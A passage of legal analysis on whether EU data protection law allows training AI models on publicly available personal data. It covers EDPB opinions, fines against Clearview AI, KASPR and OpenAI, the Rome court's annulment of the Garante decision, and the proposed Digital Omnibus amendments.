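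A council publishes its minutes so that residents can check what it decided. If it later wanted to train a chatbot on them, it would have to apply this test. A company that crawls the minutes could argue that the test does not apply to it, because it is collecting the data for the first time and never shared the council's purpose. Even if that is right, the company must specify its own purpose. The difference between the two purposes also matters in the balancing test, because a resident who spoke about bus routes would not expect her words to train a chatbot.

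"Training AI" is probably too vague a purpose. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells authorities to expect some detail even at an early stage, such as the type of model and what it should be able to do.

Publishers of open datasets have particular trouble with this principle, because a licence that lets anyone use the text for anything hardly specifies a purpose. A publisher could choose a narrower purpose, such as improving language models for Slovak, and select the text to suit it. But it can't easily stop someone else from downloading the same files to look for people's addresses.

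### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

In the same opinion, which the Irish authority requested, the EDPB distinguishes three scenarios in which a developer used personal data in training without a legal basis.

In the first, the model still contains personal data and the same company later uses the model. If an authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, the company cannot keep using them. Without such an order, the authority must assess case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in that assessment.

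In the second scenario, a different company uses the model and must carry out an appropriate check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully. It should consider the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance.

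In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type into it.

In all three scenarios, authorities can act against the original training by fining the developer, temporarily restricting the processing or ordering the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the deletion of the entire dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, how serious the breach was and what a remedy would cost. National law can go further. The EDPB points out that Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

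In the second scenario, the EDPB's criteria mainly concern things a small business could find out without inspecting billions of documents, such as the developer's stated sources and published rulings. Documentation that says only that the data were publicly available gives the business almost nothing to check. The opinion deals with models, but the EDPB's scraping draft similarly tells developers to consider the datasets they intend to use when assessing whether their processing is lawful. Alston & Bird notes that the scraping draft also matters to businesses that only use AI products.

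The third scenario gives developers an incentive to break the law, because a developer could train a model unlawfully and still leave its customers free to use it. The authorities' power to order deletion reduces that incentive, but it is less effective against a developer that has closed down or has no presence in the EU. The main protection is therefore the strict standard for calling a model anonymous.

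### When a model is anonymous

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through prompts, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous.

A model that anyone can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use, because unknown people may attack it with unknown methods. Output filters reduce what prompts reveal but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. Authorities should also examine how the developer chose and filtered the data and trained the model, and how well the model resisted known attacks in tests. The test results cover only the attacks that the developer tried. If an authority cannot confirm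 from the documentation that the safeguards work, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB secretariat (2025) acknowledged that this standard is hard to meet. The Pythia models that Subramani and colleagues tested would probably not meet it, because they reproduced email addresses from their training data.

The opinion predates the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one holder but not for another. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, says that the EDPB's newer draft on anonymisation takes that ruling into account. A business that can only send prompts to a model might now argue that, for that business, the model contains no personal data. It would still need evidence that prompts do not reveal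 any.

### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR treats scientific research more generously than most other processing. The EDPB published draft guidelines on these rules in April 2026. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that they cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, and that the consultation ran until 25 June. EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the draft, stresses that the activity must be "genuinely scientific".

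The draft lists six factors:

1. The researchers work methodically, for example by following a research plan.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field.
3. They aim for verifiable results, share them and open their methods and data to criticism.
4. They are qualified, or work under someone who is, and can choose their questions and methods independently.
5. They aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if they also hope to make money.
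6. The work could contribute something new or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. Otherwise, those running it must justify calling it research. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up qualifies because it studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify. The shop-review corpus that Şilcenco and colleagues published has a better claim to be research than the retailer's analysis, because other researchers can examine its methods and results.

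### What the research rules change

A public authority cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks, so public universities often use the public-interest basis in Article 6(1)(e) instead. EU or national law must give them the task. The EDPB cites such laws in several countries, including Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. It notes that a private institute can also use this basis if such a law covers it. Otherwise the institute can rely on legitimate interest, and genuine research often carries significant weight in that assessment.

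Under purpose limitation, the GDPR also presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose. In another of the EDPB's examples, a private institute collects public social media posts to study a dialect, then uses them to develop a spelling app for a second research project. The institute does not need to carry out the compatibility test, but it must check again that it has a legal basis. Researchers may also keep data for longer, but only if they have a particular field of research in mind.

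For sensitive data, researchers can use the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, or an exemption in EU or national law. Denmark, Germany and Sweden, among others, have such exemptions, but the conditions differ, and the EDPB has not reviewed these national laws. A German university therefore cannot assume that its exemption would cover a partner in Denmark. The separate restriction on data about criminal convictions still applies to research.

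These advantages depend on the safeguards that Article 89 requires. Researchers must use anonymous data if that would serve their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. They may use data that directly identify people only where strictly necessary. Researchers studying dialect rarely need usernames, but those studying party leaders' posts need to know who wrote them. Other safeguards include ethical review, secure servers and contracts that prohibit recipients from passing the data on.

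Hernandez Cruz and colleagues cited Article 89 as a source of exemptions for public data. Article 89(1) imposes duties, and Article 89(2) allows EU or national law to limit some rights, such as access and objection, where they would seriously impair the research. A researcher who wants such an exemption has to find the EU or national law that grants it.

Article 85 separately requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression, and to make exemptions where necessary. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, exempts processing for academic expression from many GDPR rules where compliance would be incompatible with that purpose. A historian who names a living politician in a book has a clear claim to such an exemption. A researcher who quotes forum posts to support a published argument may have one too. The publisher of a billion-page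 corpus, most of which nobody has read, has a much weaker claim because they are supplying raw material rather than expressing anything about the people in it.

### From a university server to a commercial product

A Finnish university might collect the sample forum thread to study how people write about divorce. It could rely on its public-interest task as its legal basis, remove the usernames and keep the posts on a server that only its researchers can use. If it shared the posts with a second university for another study, neither would need to apply the compatibility test, but each would still need a legal basis and an exception for any sensitive data.

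Releasing the dataset for anyone to download is much harder to justify. The university would no longer know who had the posts, so it could not control access or hold recipients to confidentiality. The EDPB accepts that running a research database can itself count as research, but in its example, approved researchers study pupils' records remotely and cannot download any personal data. The EDPB also considers publishing directly identifiable data appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent. Because an open release permits uses other than research, the university probably could not rely on the presumption of compatibility for all of them.

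There are good scientific reasons for openness, and the EDPB's third factor reflects them. Hong and colleagues could find passports and résumés in CommonPool only because they could download it. But a university can allow scrutiny without giving the files to everyone. It could ask applicants for their names and research plans, or release only web addresses, as *RefinedGAW* did.

If a company downloads the open dataset and trains a commercial chatbot on it, the company itself becomes a controller. It cannot rely on the university's public-interest task, or on a research exemption for sensitive data that does not cover its own work. It could argue that the chatbot is research, since the GDPR's recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific research, but that argument would be weak if the company kept its methods and results secret. It would then need to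 meet the conditions of legitimate interest, inform people and find an exception that allows it to process any account of a member's depression.

The university is not, in principle, responsible for the company's training, but it is responsible for its own decision to release the posts. A research-only licence would help it show that it had released them only for research, although an anonymous downloader could ignore the terms. If the licence expressly allowed commercial use, the university could hardly make that claim.

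### Copyright exceptions are not a legal basis

EU copyright law has its own rules for text and data mining, which people sometimes mistake for permission to use personal data. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has objected. Article 3 gives research organisations a broader exception for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

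Lawyers still dispute how far these exceptions cover AI. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discusses whether Article 4 covers the training of language models, though he considers the question hypothetical in that case. His opinion does not bind the Court of Justice.

Even if the Court eventually decides that the exception covers training, that would not provide a legal basis for using personal data. Article 28 of the same directive requires any processing of personal data under it to comply with the GDPR.

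## Penalties against companies that relied on public data

European authorities fined Clearview AI, which collected photographs, KASPR, which collected contact details, and OpenAI, which collected text. Each company argued that the data was already visible to other people. Where a company had an office largely determined whether its fine stood and whether authorities could collect it.

### Clearview AI

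Clearview AI, an American company, sells a face search service. It copies photographs from news sites, social networks and other public web pages, then converts each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing its features. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger and receives matching photos with links to the source pages, which often name the person. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said the database held more than 30 billion photos.

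Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to a French fine by saying that the company collected only publicly available information, like any other search engine. He added that Clearview could not delete French people's data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether the person in it is French. Someone who builds a dataset from web text could similarly argue that a name doesn't show whether a person is French.

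The CNIL agreed that the photos Clearview collected were freely accessible but rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis. In its view, people who post a photo do not expect it to feed a face-recognition system that police can use. The templates, numerical descriptions of faces that identify people, are also special-category data. Someone who posts a holiday photo has not published a template of their face, so Clearview could hardly rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. Clearview also could not call the templates incidental, as a developer might call a stray diagnosis in a web crawl, because its product depends on them.

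| Authority | Year of fine | Amount | Further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Banned further collection and ordered deletion |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Ordered deletion; Clearview appealed |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Banned further collection and ordered deletion |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | Added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it complied |
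| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Threatened up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and each authority could act for people in its own country. The EU fines and the extra French penalty total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying the company had no customers or place of business in the EU. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria.

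Authorities have found it easier to act against Clearview's users than against Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the service unlawfully. A dataset builder with no presence in Europe may be as hard to reach as Clearview, but authorities can more easily reach a European company that trains on its dataset.

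### The British case on territorial reach

Clearview's British appeal concerned whether the GDPR and its UK successor apply to a company with no office or customers in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour there, which would normally bring it under the law. The tribunal still cancelled the fine, because Clearview's customers were police and security bodies of other countries, and the judges thought the law did not cover the activities of foreign states.

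The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion does not protect a private company just because it sells to foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken the law, so its ruling on jurisdiction did not settle the fine.

The judges also read "monitoring" broadly, saying it can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone may later use to profile a person. This matters for builders outside the EU who crawl European pages once and never offer anyone there a service. Such a builder could argue that a text corpus isn't meant for looking people up. That argument would be weaker for a dataset that keeps usernames and dates beside each post, since a user could easily sort it by author. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, but it interprets wording that the two versions of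 the GDPR share.

### KASPR

KASPR, a French company, sells a browser extension to salespeople and recruiters. A customer who visits someone's LinkedIn profile can use it to get that person's work contact details from a database of about 160 million contacts. Several people complained to the CNIL after companies used the extension to get their details and approach them.

LinkedIn members can show their contact details to everyone on the network, only their direct (first-degree) contacts, those people's own (second-degree) contacts as well, or nobody. KASPR relied on legitimate interest to collect the details, including those that members had limited to their first- and second-degree contacts. The CNIL held that KASPR had no legal basis for collecting these restricted details.

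The setting was decisive because it recorded what each person expected. A member who chooses it accepts that a friend of a friend may write to her, but has no reason to expect a company to copy her phone number and sell it to people outside that circle. In most crawls of the open web, the dataset builder has to guess people's expectations from the type of site and its terms, whereas KASPR could have known them from the members' own choices.

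In December 2024 the CNIL fined KASPR €240,000 and ordered it to stop collecting details that members had restricted and to delete those it already had. If KASPR could not tell which details these were, it had to inform the people in its database and let them object. The CNIL did not order it to delete details that members had shown to everyone, so public visibility helped KASPR on the question of legal basis.

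The CNIL's other objections to KASPR applied even to members who had hidden none of their details. The company had kept people's details for five years and restarted that period whenever they changed jobs, so someone who changed jobs often might never leave the database. It had begun informing people only in 2022, about four years after it started collecting data, and then only in English. When people asked where it had got their details, its answers were too general. No court appears to have overturned the decision, and KASPR could not easily ignore it because the company is based in France.

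### What the Garante decided about OpenAI

OpenAI's case is the closest of the three to the builders' claim because it involved a web corpus. Italy's Garante opened the case after a software fault on 20 March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on nine conditions but continued investigating.

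According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), or Decision 755, OpenAI said that more than 99% of its data for initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that the rest was licensed or made by OpenAI. The company said it had left out pages that required an account and websites with large volumes of personal data. But it said it could not exclude personal information altogether, because its models needed it to learn how language works and to answer users' questions.

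OpenAI also argued that the GDPR had not applied when it collected the text, because it was then an American company that offered nothing to people in the EU. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and in its view the GDPR became relevant only once Europeans discovered the service. The Garante replied that a company offers a service through its own actions, whether or not anyone has discovered it. ChatGPT was open to people in the EU from the first day, so the GDPR applied from that day.

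OpenAI said that it relied on legitimate interest, but its lawyers did not start their assessment of that basis until 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante therefore found that OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis before the processing began. This breached the GDPR's accountability principle, which a company could breach even if its data collection would have passed the balancing test.

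The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training. It referred that question to the Irish authority because it considered the matter ongoing and OpenAI by then had an establishment in Ireland. It also did not find that the original crawl in the United States had broken the GDPR. That might reassure a builder outside the EU, but only until it offered Europeans a service that relied on the data.

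The Garante addressed public availability when it considered what OpenAI had told people. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other documents it had published since 2016, some of which explained that it trained models on public internet data. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people, especially those who did not use ChatGPT, would have read them. It also did not see why people could have expected OpenAI to train models on their public data, even if the documents had been adequate. When it set the fine, it found that non-users had practically no expectation of such use, and that those affected potentially included the whole Italian population.

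In this part of the decision, the Garante relied on Article 13, which covers data that a controller collects from the data subject. Text scraped from other people's websites normally falls under Article 14, which has an exception for disproportionate effort. No judge has tested this weakness. The finding might have partly survived a challenge, because the Garante also relied on the general principle of transparency, which applies however a controller gets the data.

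The fine was €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's turnover in 2023. Most reports gave only the total, but less of it concerned training data than they might suggest:

| Breach | Amount |
|---|---|
| No demonstrated legal basis, poor information for users and non-users, and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered in April 2023 | €5.68 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | €320,000 |

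The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell people how ChatGPT uses their data and how to object.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. It accepted the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not rule on the other nine, which included the legal basis for training and the information owed to the public. The annulment therefore does not support the view that training on public data is lawful.

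The outcome depended on timing. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Garante formally opened proceedings on 26 January 2024, when OpenAI did not yet have a lead supervisory authority in the EU. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which triggered the one-stop-shop mechanism. The Garante issued its fine in November.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment during a case. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance.

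The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. OpenAI had failed to identify a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT, and no later event could change that. The Garante had therefore kept the breaches it considered complete and sent Ireland the continuing ones, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people. The judge found nothing in the law to support this division. The EDPB had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which implies that it can also arise with completed ones. A court would also have to examine the merits before it could tell which authority should have heard the case, because it is often unclear whether a breach is continuing.

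Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticise the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If Italy has lost its power and Ireland never gained any, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at launch. They suggest the EU Court of Justice may need to decide this.

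The judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction between finished and continuing breaches, so Christakis and Monga are too harsh when they say that she discarded it without examining it. But her reasons explain why Italy had to hand over the case, and do not show that Ireland can punish finished conduct. The EDPB's opinion implies that Ireland can, because it says that the transferred case continues before the new lead authority. Until the Irish authority tries, the gap that Christakis and Monga describe remains a serious but unconfirmed possibility.

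The gap matters less for the main question about public data, because the Garante never decided whether legitimate interest could cover OpenAI's training and left that question to Ireland. The annulment removed a finding that OpenAI had documented its legal basis too late.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* presents the case as a model for foreign companies, which could launch without an EU office and then open one in a convenient country before any authority reaches a final decision. The judgment makes this possible, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned it, because the company set up its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban and said it had been working on the move before the data breach.

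When PPC Land reported on the case in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. No news of an appeal appears to have followed. In September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) named OpenAI among the companies whose AI work it supervises, but it does not appear to have published a decision on whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

### How far the first two cases apply to text

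Customers use Clearview and KASPR to learn more about a particular person. A developer who trains a model on forum posts usually has no interest in who wrote them. This difference matters in the balancing test because someone whose sentence is one of billions in a dataset is less likely to get a sales call or a police visit as a result. Clearview's fines therefore don't show that authorities will treat every large crawl as equally intrusive.

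The reasoning about expectations applies better to machine-learning datasets. In all three cases the authorities accepted that people had made some information visible, then asked what those people expected others to do with it. Someone who writes a restaurant review may expect diners to read it and search engines to find it, but would hardly expect a company to add it to a sales database or train a language model on it. The model developer's use will probably affect the reviewer less than the sales database would, but the developer still has to show this with safeguards.

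KASPR's case also helps to separate text that anyone can read from text that only people with an account or a connection can read. Builders often call both "publicly available". A crawler that never logs in cannot collect details that a network shows only to a member's contacts. But someone with access may copy the restricted text into a dataset, where the network no longer limits who can read it. A builder who downloads that dataset would then hold text that its authors had shown only to a limited audience. Recording how each source was accessed would help the builder avoid this.

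A corpus can also become a lookup tool. If a publisher released the sample forum thread with usernames, dates and a search box, anyone could type in a member's username and read ten years of posts about her divorce. Even if the publisher only wanted to help researchers find examples of informal writing, this product would be much more like KASPR's. Removing the search box would only partly solve the problem, because anyone who downloads the files can search them. Removing the usernames and separating the posts would reduce it further.

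The difference between the companies matters least for the formal duties. The Garante criticised OpenAI for telling non-users nothing about training, and the CNIL criticised KASPR for telling people too late. OpenAI still had to have a legal basis ready and publish proper information, even though it had no interest in particular individuals. Breaches of these duties are also the easiest for an authority to prove, since it only needs to ask for a document and check its date.

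### Guidance, fines and changes without fines

Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum just after the Rome ruling, argued that regulators had produced far more guidance on scraping and AI training than enforcement. In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force published preliminary views in May 2024. After Italy's fine, an official from another country told Christakis that the country's decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published soon. It had not been published by March 2026, when the Rome ruling overturned the only decision about ChatGPT's launch.

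His count is deliberately narrow. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis. But that fine concerned how the service handled its users' data, and the Garante left the training of the model to a separate investigation. Christakis's argument holds for scraped text. The EDPB and several national authorities have explained in detail how legitimate interest should work, but no published fine still in force shows how they would apply that guidance to a web corpus.

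Even a large fine may not survive in court. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon for its advertising practices. The court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but annulled the fine because the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. According to PPC Land, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested. The contested fines may still be upheld.

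Regulators have also changed companies' behaviour without fining them, and these changes helped the people whose data was used more than Clearview's unpaid fines did. After the temporary ban, OpenAI published a notice about training, introduced an age check and let people who did not use ChatGPT object to the use of their data. OpenAI told the Garante that non-users had no way to object before the regulator intervened. Pressure from the Irish regulator delayed Meta's training and led X to stop using Europeans' public posts for Grok.

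Most of Ireland's work on AI now takes the form of discussions with companies. The Data Protection Commission says it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, and that most of these discussions ended in recommendations. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The advantage is that the commission can ask for changes before a product reaches anyone.

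Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported a similar result in December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but they agreed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The Commission said clearly that such training does not comply with the GDPR. It has not said as clearly whether training on public text complies.

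Negotiation also has drawbacks. It works best with companies that want to stay on good terms with a regulator, and Clearview evidently did not. In early 2025, the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026), and Christakis points to their failure to engage with GDPR requirements. Other builders also learn very little from private recommendations. A university deciding whether to release a crawl cannot read what the Irish authority told OpenAI, and someone whose posts are in that crawl cannot rely on those recommendations in court.

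The CNIL's decision against KASPR imposed a modest fine but gave more useful guidance than decisions with much larger ones. The CNIL explained which details the company could not collect, what it had to do with those it already had, and which duties still applied to details that everyone could see. Builders of web corpora would learn from a comparable decision how much filtering is enough and when a public notice can replace individual notices. The Irish inquiry into Grok's training could produce such a decision.

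## Whether the proposed GDPR amendment would make the claim true

EU lawmakers could make the builders' claim true by changing the GDPR. They are negotiating an amendment that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI, but it is not yet law.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other EU digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Once it does, the three institutions will negotiate a final text.

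A companion law that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July, as Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). It did not change the rules on training data described here.

### The Commission's text and the Council's

EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The last column of the table follows Cornelißen's account of the Council's position.

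| | Current GDPR | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Information is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person | Definition unchanged, but pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Available if the controller meets the three conditions | Article 88c names AI development and operation | Article 88bis does the same |
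| Incidental sensitive data | No express exception | New exception for controllers that try to avoid collecting such data and remove what they find | Similar exception, for incidental and residual data only |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons, and the controller may have compelling grounds to refuse | "Unconditional" | The existing right under Article 21 |

### Could a builder say the text is not personal data?

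The Commission's new definition would have given the most support to the assumption that public text is not personal data. Under it, information would not be personal for an organisation "where that entity cannot identify the natural person" by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information also would not become personal "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" of identifying someone.

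The first part resembles the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. But in a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) say the definition clearly goes beyond the case law and strongly urge lawmakers not to adopt it.

Suppose a publisher removes the chemistry teacher's name from the island council's minutes about her. The publisher could still find the original by searching for a sentence from it, but under the Commission's definition it could argue that it is not reasonably likely to do so because it does not care who she is. The EDPB currently gives little weight to a lack of motivation, but the argument would be stronger under a test based on what one organisation is likely to do. The publisher could also try to argue that the islanders who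 would recognise her don't count. Even if both arguments succeeded, it would have processed her personal data when its crawler copied the page with her name on it.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had opposed this change since February. They left the definition unchanged. Their new Article 25a covers only pseudonymised data. It could help a developer who buys a dataset in which codes replace names and who cannot trace the people in it. It would rarely help with scraped text, because the developer can usually look up the original page.

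Article 25a would not protect an open release either. Cornelißen explains that passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people counts as processing personal data again. A dataset that anyone can download is very likely to reach such a person.

The Commission's definition could still return during the negotiations. Law professor Douwe Korff warns that attempts to revive it continue and argues that it would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

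### Does the AI clause remove the balancing test?

The Commission's proposed Article 88c covers processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating an AI system or model. A controller could carry out this processing "for legitimate interests within the meaning of Article 6(1)(f)", unless another law explicitly requires consent or the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override the controller's interests. The second exception repeats Article 6(1)(f) almost word for word.

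The Commission therefore kept both the necessity condition and the balancing test. Its article would mainly affect the legitimate-interest condition, because a developer could cite it instead of arguing that building a model qualifies. Few developers need that help now that the Court has accepted in *KNLTB* that a commercial interest can be legitimate.

However, the Commission clumsily joined the two exceptions with "and", so a company could argue that a person's rights prevail only if another law also requires consent. The reference to Article 6(1)(f) makes that reading unlikely. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, the EDPB and the EDPS consider the article unnecessary, because the EDPB had already confirmed in 2024 that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. If lawmakers keep the article, both bodies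 want it to mention all three conditions expressly.

Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers reached a similar conclusion in a German data protection journal. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of their article, they think the Commission's clause essentially confirms existing law and does not solve companies' main problems.

The Council's version is more controversial. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, calls it "digital expropriation". In noyb's reading, the Council assumes that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest, which would let them use almost any personal data they can obtain. That would include decades-old posts and data about people who have never been their customers.

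Cornelißen, by contrast, thinks the Council's text keeps the balancing test, because the new article relies on Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, though he calls that basis shaky.

noyb makes two claims of different strength. It first describes the processing as "automatically" lawful, but later says that companies' interests would "generally" prevail. If the processing were automatically lawful, no court could rule for the data subject. If companies only generally prevailed, someone could still win on strong facts, such as posts she wrote as a child. But she would start at a disadvantage, whereas today the company has to show that its legal basis applies.

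The reference to Article 6(1)(f) favours Cornelißen's reading, since the balancing of interests is part of that provision. noyb is more convincing about the likely practical effect, because an article in the GDPR itself would give companies a much better argument than the AI Act's stated aims, which already helped Meta in Cologne. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* criticises the clause more cautiously than noyb does, warning that it risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

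The clause's history also suggests that governments wanted it to do more than restate existing law. In April 2026 they opposed adding it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. One Council draft moved the idea into a recital. Il Sole 24 Ore objected in *EU regulations* that an explicit article was perhaps not essential but would have given more legal certainty. A September compromise then restored the article, as Tar reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026). The governments may have wanted only that certainty, but a judge could infer that they meant to favour AI developers.

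The Court's *ASNEF* ruling limited what a member state could do, so it does not settle whether the amendment would make the claim true. The EU's legislators can amend the GDPR, as long as they respect the Charter, which makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right.

### Sensitive data that a crawl picks up

The proposed exception for sensitive data would change the law more than the clause on legitimate interest would. At present, a developer whose crawler collects someone's diagnosis has to rely on the EDPB's analogy with search engines, which is based on *GC and Others*. The Court has never applied that reasoning to AI training. An express exception would remove much of the legal risk for developers who meet its conditions.

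Under the Commission's text, the controller must take appropriate measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in a dataset used for training, testing or validation, it must remove them. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", the controller must instead protect the data from "being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure to third parties.

This alternative to removal would be of little use to someone who publishes a full-text dataset. Publishing the text discloses it to third parties, so the publisher would have to remove every diagnosis they found. A company that keeps its corpus private and filters its model's output could benefit much more.

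The duty to remove sensitive data applies only once the controller has identified them, which could discourage developers from looking. The strength of that incentive depends on which measures regulators accept as appropriate. If they required developers to search a sample of the corpus, a developer could not avoid the duty by remaining ignorant. The exception would protect very few people if regulators accepted masking email addresses as enough, but they seem unlikely to, since masking does nothing to avoid collecting health data.

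The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the exception but asked lawmakers to clarify its scope and require safeguards throughout a system's life. EDRi opposes the exception. If lawmakers keep it, EDRi wants it to cover only data that appear incidentally and to require developers to prove that removal is technically impossible, not just burdensome.

The Council seems to have moved towards both demands. According to Cornelißen, its exception covers only incidental remnants of sensitive data, and a company that finds such data must delete them unless that is technically impossible. The exception would therefore not cover a medical chatbot developer who deliberately scrapes patient forums. Industry groups still support it. Their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (IVSZ, 2026) welcomes the Council's decision to keep the exception but complains that the September compromise does too little for AI development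 overall.

### Objecting without giving a reason

The Commission's text would give people who want their data left out a stronger right to object than current law does. Article 88c would require developers to give them "an unconditional right to object to the processing of their personal data". Anna, who wanted her forum posts removed after a colleague recognised her, would no longer need to explain her situation, and the company could not refuse by citing its own compelling grounds. She would still have to learn that the dataset existed and help the company find her posts.

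The Council refers instead to the existing right to object in Article 21, which requires Anna to give reasons. noyb points out that this right would apply even if the new article did not mention it, which is correct for a scraper relying on legitimate interest. According to Cornelißen, the Council would apply the right to AI processing on any legal basis. Article 21 generally covers only legitimate interest and public tasks, so the extension would help some people, such as customers whose data a company processes under a contract, but would add nothing for most people whose text a crawler collects.

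The Commission also wants to let controllers refuse an access request if the person "abuses the rights" for purposes other than protecting their data. A dataset publisher might use this rule against an author who requests her posts for use in a copyright claim. The EDPB and the EDPS think that a person's wider purpose should not determine whether a request is abusive.

### The Council vote and the Parliament

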